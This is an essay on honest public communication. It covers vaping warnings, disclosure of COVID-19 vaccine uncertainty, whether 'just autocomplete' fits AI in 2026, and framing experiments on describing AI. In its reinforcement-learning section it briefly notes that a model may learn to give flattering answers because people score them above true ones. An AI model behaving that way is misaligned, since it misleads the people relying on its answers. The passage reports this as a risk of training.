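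Teenagers and smokers both see the warnings meant for teenagers and the advice meant for smokers, so a single label could try to serve both groups. In one experiment, 483 American adults who did not regularly smoke saw different labels for e-cigarettes. "This product is not a safe alternative to cigarettes" made them think vaping was more harmful. A label that said no tobacco product is safe but that this one carried substantially lower risks than cigarettes did not significantly change their views in either direction. East and colleagues found no study that had tried such a balanced message on young people, the group that defenders of the slogan most want to protect.

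### The British and American approaches

British and American packets carry similar warnings. The British ones describe nicotine as "a highly addictive substance" and the American ones as "an addictive chemical", and neither compares vaping with smoking. Official advice differs more. British health authorities recommend vapes as an aid to quitting, and the government has paid for a "swap to stop" scheme. When the government announced a ban on disposable vapes in January 2024, officials and leading doctors in England repeated the line "if you smoke, vaping is much safer; if you don't smoke, don't vape."

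That sentence is short and true, but it has not stopped the mistake from spreading. The share of British smokers who thought e-cigarettes were less harmful than cigarettes fell from 32.4% in January 2022 to 21.0% in January 2024. The decline then slowed, which Jackson and colleagues think may be partly due to the official message. They also suggest that the share had less room to fall because so few smokers still held the accurate belief. A short, clear official message may do little to counter years of alarming headlines.

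British candour about vaping does not seem to have led large numbers of non-smoking children to vape. Among 11- to 17-year-olds who have never smoked, 1.4% vaped in 2026, down from a peak of 2.3% in 2023. These figures can't be compared directly with the American ones, which include teenagers who also smoke. The fall began before the ban on disposable vapes took effect in June 2025, though the ban may have contributed to it. Restricting a product instead of misdescribing it can also harm smokers. After the ban, 13% of people who had used disposables said they were smoking more.

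## COVID-19 vaccines: reassurance against full disclosure

Health agencies warned smokers that vaping wasn't safe, and often left out how much worse smoking was. With COVID-19 vaccines, by contrast, officials had a reason to play down side effects and gaps in the evidence, because they wanted as many people as possible to accept the vaccines. Several groups of researchers tested whether this would have helped, by giving some people reassurance and others a fuller account. Admitting a real flaw made people less willing to have a vaccine. But vague reassurance did not make them more willing, and admitting uncertainty usually did little harm as long as the message expressed it as a number.

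### Bad news against vague reassurance

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Participants read a description of a hypothetical vaccine and said whether they would accept it. Some descriptions were vague and reassuring, while others gave specific good or bad features. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* (Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns) quotes some of the wording. A vague description called the vaccine "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable", while a negative one said it was less effective, or less safe, than a flu vaccine.

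People who read the bad news were less willing to have the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. The vague descriptions did not raise willingness, and they lowered trust and left people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that specific descriptions of good or neutral features did increase support. Stedtnitz and colleagues point out that willingness was only slightly lower after the bad news than after the vague reassurance. Officials therefore have little to gain from being vague about bad news, and no reason to be vague about good news.

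Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, calls the hesitancy that follows bad news "reason-based". Suppose a woman learns that a vaccine causes fever more often than a flu jab does. She may hesitate, but she knows why, and a doctor can tell her how long the fever lasts and how it compares with the disease. If she hears only that the side effects are "acceptable", she may wonder what they are and who accepted them, and suspect that someone is misleading her. An agency that admits a fault in a vaccine it is promoting also gives people some reason to believe the rest of what it says.

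If a vaccine is less safe than people assumed, some of them ought to be less willing to take it. But if they refuse a vaccine that is still worth having, the refusal harms them and anyone they infect. The experiments measured how willingness changed, but not whether it changed by the right amount.

### When a confident announcement turns out to be wrong

Officials also have to think about what happens when the evidence changes. In November 2020, before effectiveness figures for the real vaccines were widely publicised, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). One group heard that it was 60% effective, that there was "a very good chance" it would work for them, and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The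 other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Both groups were then asked to imagine that, a week later, they had found better research that put the figure nearer to 40%.

At first, people who heard the cautious announcement were almost as willing to have the vaccine, and trusted the representative almost as much, as those who heard the confident one (*d* = 0.01 for both, on the same scale as the fear experiments). After the contradiction, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident announcement and ended lower (*d* = 0.34). Their willingness also fell further, although its final level was not clearly lower than the other group's (*d* = 0.20, *p* = 0.07).

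The cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40% was outside its range. Admitting doubt still seems to have reduced the harm from the error. But the two announcements differed in several ways, so it is impossible to say whether the range, the explanation or the more careful promise about restrictions made the difference.

Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a larger and cleaner test with 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Everyone in the main comparison saw the same single estimate of either the vaccine's effectiveness or its rate of serious side effects. Some also saw a range around the estimate, and others saw the range with an explanation. Later in the survey, participants learned that results from the first few months of use were at the bad end of the range. For example, the rate of serious side effects was 6 in 10,000 instead of the estimated 2 in 10,000.

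Adding a range did not reduce people's initial willingness to have the vaccine. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing than those who had seen only the single figure. The results for side effects showed the same pattern but could have been due to chance. People who had seen a range were also more likely to say they had expected the update, which may explain why it put them off less. The benefit was small, however, because the bad news lowered average willingness by only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale.

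The longer explanation had one small drawback. People who read that some side effects might appear too late for the trials to detect rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe. Their lower rating was hardly a misunderstanding, because the possibility was real.

### Putting a number on the doubt

Uncertainty reduces trust more when a message describes it only in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed in the United Kingdom. Others also read that the number was between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, or that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average effects across all four experiments, compared with giving the estimate alone.

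| How the message expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number (*d*) | Trust in its source (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| A range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A sentence like "it could be somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to imagine how much higher or lower. A range sets limits, and van der Bles and colleagues suspect that this precision makes the speaker seem less incompetent. They also tried ranges on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment answered a short survey. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment, which used COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number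 but had no effect on trust in the source.

A 2022 study by Kelp and colleagues found that a message expressing uncertainty reduced acceptance of a vaccine, especially among people who were already reluctant. Stedtnitz and colleagues object that the study compared a message with impressive figures, such as "100% effective" against severe disease, to one with no figures at all. Participants may have disliked the vagueness more than the uncertainty.

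People should trust a number a little less when they learn that it is less certain than it looked. More worryingly, participants were poor at judging how much uncertainty there was. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of a range, people did not think the number was any less certain. Adding only the word "estimated" did not lower trust, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of doubt, so an agency that relies on that word has hardly been open about simplifying.

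A message can also mislead by expressing too much doubt. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, had the CDC change its web page on vaccines and autism. The old page said there was no link, which is what a large body of research has found. The new one says that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) tested the effect on 2,989 American adults. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, those who read the new page judged vaccines riskier, were less willing to get recommended ones and trusted the CDC less, whatever their politics. The page also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link, which may have lowered trust as much as the doubt did.

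### Whether trust changes what people do

Petersen argues that openness keeps trust high for the next dose or the next pandemic. His experiments measured trust soon after people read about a vaccine, so the later benefit is a prediction. That prediction rests partly on surveys in which people who trust scientists are more willing to follow health advice, but those people also differ in many ways from people who don't trust scientists.

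Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, tried changing trust directly. They showed Germans ten real statements about COVID-19 by well-known scientists and revealed whether each had turned out to be correct. One group saw eight correct statements and two incorrect ones, and the other saw the reverse. In a preliminary test, this had produced a large difference in trust (*d* = 0.74). Among 1,707 people still unvaccinated in May 2021, those who saw eight correct statements were no more willing to get vaccinated, wear a mask or keep their distance. If anything, they were slightly less willing to get vaccinated or wear a mask. The researchers suspected that learning how often scientists had been wrong made the pandemic more frightening, and that this fear made people more careful. They again found no meaningful effect when they combined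 their results from 3,761 people.

If this holds more generally, the usual argument for candour is weaker than it sounds. In the break-even calculation for a lie about masks, people who discover the lie would still follow most later advice. But Wingen and colleagues changed trust only briefly, by showing that scientists had made bad predictions. Someone who finds that an agency hid a side effect of a vaccine they have already had may react more strongly, and for longer. Batteux and colleagues found that people with less trust in the representative were less willing to have the vaccine, but they had not varied trust independently, so their result can't show whether low trust caused the reluctance.

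*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication, and about 61% felt that key information was missing, such as harms and uncertainties. People who have already decided against a vaccine may look for someone to blame, so these answers are weak evidence about what changed their minds. But they suggest that publishing more information won't help much if people can't understand it.

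### From imagined vaccines to real ones

Nearly all of these experiments asked about intentions, and most asked about vaccines that didn't exist. Accepting or refusing an imaginary vaccine has no consequences. With a real one, people also hear from doctors, friends and the news, and have to turn up for an appointment, so the answers are a poor guide to how many people would have a real vaccine. They are more useful for comparing messages, because every group is responding to an artificial situation, but even the comparisons could change outside the experiment. In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, participants took moments to read about events a week apart. In a real week, many would have forgotten the first announcement, though journalists would probably have reminded them.

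Stedtnitz and colleagues surveyed people who were mostly keen to have a vaccine, and they warn that a more hesitant group might have reacted worse to uncertainty.

Studies of real events have had mixed results. *Updated beliefs and shaken confidence* found that an unexpected skin reaction to a COVID-19 vaccine, known as "COVID arm", made people less confident that the vaccine was safe and less willing to have another dose. A warning might have softened the surprise, as the range did for Stedtnitz's participants, but the study did not test one. A Danish survey asked people whether they had accepted a vaccine or would do so when offered one. *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* found that willingness to be vaccinated held up through March 2021, when reports linked the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine to rare blood clots.

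How people react to a risk also depends on how serious it is and what they compare it with. In *A study on the factors influencing the intention to receive booster shots*, Chinese participants' average willingness to have a booster was 4.61 before they heard of any risk. It fell to about 3.4 if the side effects were like swelling and fever, to 2.2 if the booster might cause a stroke, and to below 1.8 if it might kill. By contrast, *An effective COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy intervention focused on the relative risks* compared the risks of vaccination with those of infection, and people became slightly more willing to have a vaccine (an effect of 0.22 to 0.28). The CDC's information on side effects and effectiveness had about the same effect. Disclosing side effects can evidently make people much less willing to be vaccinated, but it doesn't always.

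### Five rules and a rewritten message

*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) proposes helping people understand the evidence and decide for themselves, rather than reassuring or alarming them. This is an unusual aim for a vaccination campaign, which normally measures its success by the number of vaccinations.

The confident announcement that Batteux and colleagues wrote makes a good test of the rules. In short, it told people that the vaccine was 60% effective, would very probably work for them, and would allow the government to end its restrictions. Here is a version that follows the rules, with invented trial results that match the 60% estimate:

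> "In a three-month trial of 30,000 people, 20 out of every 1,000 who didn't get the vaccine caught COVID-19. The vaccine cuts that to about 8 (between 6 and 10). About 2 people in 10,000 have a serious side effect (possibly up to 6). We don't know yet how long protection lasts. The vaccine can't give you COVID-19. We advise you to have it, but it's your choice."

This is only nine words longer than the confident announcement, and 20 words shorter than the cautious one that Batteux and colleagues tested.

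| Rule | Part of the message that follows it |
|---|---|
| Inform, not persuade | The figures, and "it's your choice" |
| Offer balance, not false balance | Infections prevented and serious side effects, both as numbers of people |
| Disclose uncertainties | The two ranges, and how long protection lasts |
| State evidence quality | The size and length of the trial |
| Inoculate against misinformation | "The vaccine can't give you COVID-19" |

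"60% effective" means that vaccinated people catch the disease 60% less often, so 20 cases become 20 × 0.4 = 8. If the true figure is 50%, there will be 10 cases, and if it is 70%, 6. Readers can easily misread the phrase as meaning that the vaccine works for 60 people in 100 and fails for the rest. The rewritten message lets them see the effect without knowing what "effective" means. It also drops the promise about restrictions, which depended on things nobody knew yet.

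The message is still a simplification. The vaccine prevents 12 infections per 1,000 people, or 120 per 10,000, for about 2 serious side effects per 10,000, but most infections are mild. A healthy 25-year-old would do better to compare side effects with the chance of needing hospital care for COVID-19, and an agency that has those figures by age should publish them. A strict reading of the first rule would also exclude the words "We advise you to have it", but an agency that wants people to have a vaccine is more open if it says so, and readers who have seen the figures can disagree.

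Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested the rules in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. Some of the researchers had helped to write the rules, though the team registered its plans for the experiments in advance. In April 2021 they recruited 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read a message, adapted from the National Health Service website, that said only that the vaccines were safe and effective. Another read a longer version that followed the rules and gave figures for effectiveness and side effects.

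On average, people found the two versions about equally trustworthy (5.28 out of 7 for the persuasive one and 5.39 for the balanced one) and were equally willing to get vaccinated after reading either. People with doubts about the vaccines trusted the balanced version more, and it made them less angry and less inclined to argue with it in their heads. Only the 14% or so who were keenest on the vaccines trusted the persuasive version slightly more. The balanced version therefore looks like the better choice for a health agency, since the keenest people trusted both versions highly and the doubters are the people the agency most needs to reach.

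The same researchers got a less favourable result when they tested the rules on a message about a new nuclear power plant. Readers trusted the balanced version more, but those who read the persuasive version supported nuclear power more strongly. One-sided messages can evidently win support from people who don't entirely trust them. The persuasive vaccine message may have had less room to win support because most British adults had already heard the case for vaccination many times by April 2021.

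## "Just autocomplete": how well the description fits AI in 2026

Unlike the vaguer vaccine messages in these experiments, which played down faults, the phrase "just autocomplete" plays down a chatbot's strengths by likening it to the phone feature that suggests the next word of a text message. The linguist Emily Bender, the best-known critic of human-like descriptions of AI, sincerely believes that chatbots don't understand what they write. Language models do write by repeatedly predicting what comes next, but in 2026 such models also produced proofs of famous mathematical conjectures, which nobody would expect of a phone keyboard.

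### From parrots to "probabilistic automation"

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper described a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". A parrot can say "good morning" without wishing anyone well. Bender and her colleagues worried that people would read intentions into fluent text when nobody had meant anything by it.

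Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna took the argument to general readers in *The AI Con* (2025), which treats "AI" largely as a marketing term. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue against wording that gives AI human traits, because they think it hides the limits of what they call "probabilistic automation systems". For example, saying that a chatbot "ignored" an instruction implies that it could have paid attention. The complaint goes back at least to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote that a programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

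Bender and Inie also argue that human-like wording makes people trust chatbots too much, with the worst results for those prone to delusions. Such wording also benefits the companies that sell AI. Talk of "reasoning" makes a product sound more capable, and a phrase like "the model creates realistic video" leaves out the model's builders and user, who should be held responsible for the result.

Bender and Inie cite a 2025 article which found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. According to Bender and Inie, the article treats this as a reason not to educate people about AI, which they find somewhat absurd. Leaving people ignorant so that they keep using a product is hard to defend as protecting them.

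Bender and Inie propose a milder remedy than calling AI "just autocomplete". They would describe AI by what people use it to do, and say what a system is "good for" rather than "good at". "Mathematicians used a language model to find a proof" follows their advice without crediting the model with intelligence or hiding what it can produce. "Just autocomplete" understates what the model can produce, mostly because of the word "just".

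Slogans also change meaning as people repeat them. A writer who broadly agrees with Bender recalls in The Algorithmic Bridge's *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors* that "stochastic parrot" at first captured something important about the unreliability of language models. After two years of hearing it everywhere, he thought it mostly showed which side a speaker was on. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the phrase to joke that people are parrots too. Critics and admirers of chatbots have both used the idea of prediction, and some admirers point out that neuroscientists also describe the brain as a prediction machine.

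### Sincere and insincere uses

Bender and her co-authors believe their description, so it is not a noble lie. If they are wrong, they have made an honest mistake that better evidence could correct. Director's conditions for justified lying become relevant only when someone uses the phrase without believing it.

A teacher who uses a chatbot every week to find errors in her programs might tell her class that it is "just autocomplete" because she wants them to do their own homework. If a pupil challenged her, she could say that chatbots do predict the next word. That would be paltering, because she wants the class to conclude that a chatbot can't do the homework, and she knows it can. Pupils would also stop believing her once they tried one. She could instead say, "It can probably do this exercise, but then you won't learn how." This gives them a better reason to do the work themselves, and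 they won't later discover that it was false.

Many speakers formed an opinion of chatbots some years ago and haven't checked it since, which makes them neither critics like Bender nor deceivers like the teacher. Someone who advises the public ought to check, because judgments about AI go out of date quickly. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt mocked what he saw as overblown predictions about AI, which led to a bet on whether it could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that by August 2026 he had conceded. Litt was sincere both times, and his public concession gave anyone who had relied on his earlier view a chance to update their own.

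### How a model predicts the next word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "a" 0.03, and divide the rest among tens of thousands of other tokens (these figures are invented). A program then picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

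P(whole text) = P(1st token) × P(2nd, given the 1st) × P(3rd, given the first two) × …

In the first stage of training, the model predicts each token in huge amounts of real text from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the real next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty.

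This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. If someone asks for a book by an obscure author, an invented title that sounds right may be more probable than "I don't know". This kind of error is the main thing that "autocomplete" explains well.

The word "autocomplete" is a poor guide to how difficult prediction can be. To predict reliably what follows "4,817 + 2,394 =", a model has to do something equivalent to addition, because that exact sum may never have appeared in its training text. The fact that a system produces one token at a time doesn't tell us how good its output will be, any more than the fact that a chess program makes one move at a time tells us how well it plays.

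### What the phrase leaves out

Companies don't release models straight after this first stage. They train them further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and receives a score for each. The scores may come from people, from another model or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program runs. An algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common version also discourages the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best balance between the two aims makes each answer's new probability proportional to

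old probability × e^(score/β),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to what it did before.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem 30% of the time, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 0.5, right answers get a weight of 0.3 × e² = 2.22, while wrong answers keep a weight of 0.7. The trained model would then be right 2.22 / (2.22 + 0.7) = 76% of the time. It still writes one token after another, but its probabilities now depend on what earned a high score, rather than estimating what a person would have written next. This brings different dangers from those of autocomplete, since people may give a flattering answer a higher score than a true one.

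Reinforcement learning also trains many models to write out long working before they answer, which can make them much more reliable. In Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, a small model called Gemini 3.6 Flash got all four variants of a question right four times each in 8.0% of cases when it answered immediately, and in 44.7% when it did a lot of working first.

Chatbots can use other programs too. To search the web, a model writes a request in a fixed format, an ordinary program carries out the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. It can run calculations or test code in the same way. Systems called agents repeat this loop for hours, reading error messages and trying again. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem,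 which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The theorem was first proved in the 1990s, but that proof was written for human experts and left many steps for them to fill in.

### What AI could do by late 2026

Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates the change in mathematics to about mid-May 2026, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in existence. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *Scientific American*'s *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. Around the beginning of August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

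Gowers discusses two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). One was the first construction of a "non-sofic group", which he understood to be among the most important unsolved problems in group theory. The other concerned parties where every pair of guests has one of *k* kinds of relationship. A large enough party must contain three people who all have the same kind of relationship with one another, and the proof showed that the number of guests needed to guarantee this grows faster than exponentially as *k* increases. Gowers, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime. In their introduction, Kelly and colleagues also cite a reported formalisation, in the proof checker Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

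These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only recombines what people have already written. There were no existing proofs to copy, and a proof checker rejects any argument with a missing step, however convincing it sounds. But Gowers does not think language models are better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. He argues that they work so fast that there would be far more results if they were. He also expected his account to become outdated quickly, and addressed it to readers in "the distant future (a month from now, say)".

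The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and an older Anthropic model. Claude Fable 5.2 can therefore do much more paid work than "just autocomplete" suggests, but it still fails on most projects, which someone who had read only about the mathematics might not expect.

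Kelly and colleagues found a different weakness: even the best models sometimes get easy questions wrong. The five best models averaged about 86% when they had to get every variant of a question right every time. Across all the models, scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest. People might not have met that standard either, but the study didn't test this because it asked each person a question only once.

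Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in 23% of families (0.912¹⁶). It did so in 63%, because it got some questions wrong repeatedly and most others right every time. It is hard for users to tell in advance which questions these will be, since a model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Whether a question includes pictures is a better guide. The nine best models met the strict standard for 83% to 97% of text-only families and 64% to 89% of those with pictures.

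How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. The people in the study did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but were among the tasks the models got wrong most often.

The word "autocomplete" would lead people to expect only some of these errors. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle even though a key detail was different, or accepted a false assumption in the question, which does look like completing a familiar pattern. Mistakes in reading pictures were about nine times as common, and someone who had heard only that chatbots predict the next word would have no reason to watch for them.

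None of this shows that language models understand what they write. Bender and Inie say that "even the most flawless execution" of a task would not make a system intelligent, so a proof cannot refute their claim. But a claim compatible with any performance can't help people predict it. Even if a chatbot understands nothing, it doesn't follow that it can't do difficult mathematics. Bender and Inie do predict that the systems are likely to deliver less than their human-like language leads people to expect. This still holds for most of the freelance projects, but in mathematics the systems have done better than many experts expected.

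### What the public thinks chatbots do

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about how AI works. Mishra (2026) analysed the full data in *How do people think AI works?*. One question was what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt.

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
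| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% |

Mishra counts only the second answer as correct. He worries that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. This is plausible, but it is his interpretation, and the poll didn't measure it. Only 51% knew that AI systems can make things up. Bender and Inie would object to that wording too, because "making things up" suggests intent, but the phrase is short and familiar, and it describes a risk that about half of people don't know about.

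People don't seem to learn how chatbots work by using them. Among regular users in 2025, 27% chose next-word guessing and 44% chose the database, almost the same as for everyone else. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 49% of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. If regular use made so little difference, that growth alone has probably not corrected the mistake.

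The "correct" answer is also a simplification. "Guessing" fits a model fresh from its first stage of training better than one that has gone through reinforcement learning, and it doesn't cover working through a problem or running code. A chatbot that searches the web does look things up, though it then writes its own answer instead of copying one from a database. The poll's question about how AI learns to write has the same problem. The answer that Mishra considers most accurate, that it read huge amounts of text, was chosen by 39%, while 23% said that people typed in answers to millions of questions. The second answer is wrong as a full account, but companies do pay people to write example answers and to rate the ones that AI produces. Some of the people who chose it may have known about this work, which the preferred answer leaves out.

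People's ideas of what AI can do are separate from their ideas of how it works. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, compared the expectations of American adults with those of the company's staff. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the results, the survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. But only 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. On average, American workers thought AI would be able to do 28% of their own work by then, while the staff said 75%.

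The staff use the most advanced systems every day, but they are not a neutral standard, because they chose to work for a company whose success depends on those systems improving. The public's figures leave out people who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% depending on the question. Even so, a large minority of Americans expect far more of AI than anyone would of autocomplete. When pollsters repeated the survey in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

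Many people may find "just autocomplete" convincing because it fits their own experience. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, call the technology "underwhelming in daily use" but find its direction terrifying. Sacher and colleagues report that 26% of American adults who use AI at work say it cuts task time to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails sees very little of what it can do when given 30 hours and a proof checker.

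Pollsters also have trouble keeping up. On 21 November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI will be able to solve problems "that the best human mathematicians can't". By then AI had already solved several that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. A well-informed person might still have answered no, reasoning that humans would have solved them eventually. The answers therefore would not show how many people knew what AI had done that summer.

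### When the phrase helps and when it misleads

Whether "just autocomplete" improves someone's judgment depends on what they believed before and what they want to know. The table compares what two people might expect from a chatbot, one who thinks it looks up answers and one who has accepted that it is just autocomplete.

| Request | "It looks up answers" | "It's just autocomplete" | A better expectation in late 2026 |
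|---|---|---|---|
| A source for an obscure claim | A real source | Perhaps an invented one | Perhaps an invented one, so open the link |
| A riddle with one detail changed | The right answer, or none | The answer to the familiar riddle | Usually the right answer, occasionally the familiar one |
| A proof of an unsolved conjecture | Nothing, as there is no answer to find | Nonsense that resembles a proof | Sometimes a correct proof |
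| The number of keys on a ring in a photograph | No clear expectation | No clear expectation | Often right, but count them yourself |

The phrase is most useful in the first row. Someone who believes AI looks up answers in a database has a dangerous misconception if they are about to cite a source in a court case or a school essay, and "autocomplete" gives them a description closer to the truth. In the poll, 72% of people chose one of the wrong answers, so the correction could reach many people, though it does nothing for the 28% who already knew.

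The phrase "just autocomplete" does harm when people use it to decide what AI can't do. Programmers deciding which skills to learn, small firms deciding how well to protect their computers, and voters weighing up a law on AI all need to know what the strongest systems can achieve. The mechanism matters less to them than the results, and "just" leads them to expect too little. The mistake is also likely to grow as the systems improve. Judged by the Remote Labor Index, the assumption that AI could do almost no freelance work was nearly right in October 2025 but badly wrong 13 months later.

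An honest speaker can keep the useful part of the slogan by dropping "just" and adding what it leaves out: "A chatbot writes by predicting what comes next, so it can state something false as smoothly as something true. It can also do some expert work, so it's better to check its answers than to assume they're wrong." This takes about ten seconds longer to say. It corrects the belief that a chatbot looks up answers in a database as directly as the slogan does, and it stays accurate when a model solves another famous problem.

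## Experiments on describing AI as a machine, a tool or a companion

People who defend or attack describing AI as "just autocomplete" mostly assume that descriptions of AI affect how much people rely on it. Researchers have tested this by giving randomly assigned groups different descriptions of the same technology. Describing AI as a companion led people to attribute more of a mind to it, but describing it as a machine or a tool hardly changed their beliefs about its mind. None of these descriptions clearly changed how often people accepted its answers overall. Replacing human-like words with plainer ones had little or no immediate effect on people's opinions.

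### Three videos about language models

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2024 study of 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI. Each participant watched one of three videos or none. The videos all lasted under five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and section on how language models learn from data.

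In the rest of the machine video, the narrator explained next-word prediction. The tool video instead covered common uses and gave tips on writing requests. The companion video presented language models as possible social partners with intentions, and showed a robot where the others showed a box.

The machine video is a better test of an honest explanation than of the slogan "just autocomplete", because the narrator said that models "simply predict what word comes next" but also that they were transforming society.

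Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 across the other three groups. People who saw no video averaged 2.44, and the published figures imply about 2.38 for the machine and tool groups together. That difference of 0.06 could easily be chance, so neither the machine video nor the tool video noticeably lowered people's belief in these capacities.

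| Kind of capacity | After the companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Even after the companion video, most people were far from thinking that chatbots have feelings. But the effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers did draw conclusions of their own. They also rated language models as more human-like (2.62 against 2.15). The reported test implies an effect of about *d* = 0.38, slightly larger than the average for fear appeals.

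Seeing AI as more human-like did not go with trusting it more. People trusted the models' output most after the tool video (4.77) and least after the companion video (4.31). Those who saw the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who saw no video (4.98 versus 4.48). Calling AI "only a tool" to make people cautious may therefore make them more comfortable with it, although the tips in the tool video alone could have had that effect.

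### Reliance on right and wrong answers

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight obscure questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. With each question they saw an answer and an explanation from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers counted participants as relying on Theta when they chose its answer.

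Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half also contradicted themselves, whether or not they were right. In one, Theta answered that our eyes produce more reflex tears, the kind that onions cause, than basal tears, which keep the eye moist. Two sentences later it gave the opposite answer.

The companion video again led people to attribute greater mental capacities to language models, but the videos had no clear effect on overall reliance (*p* = 0.49).

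| Video | Answers on which people agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

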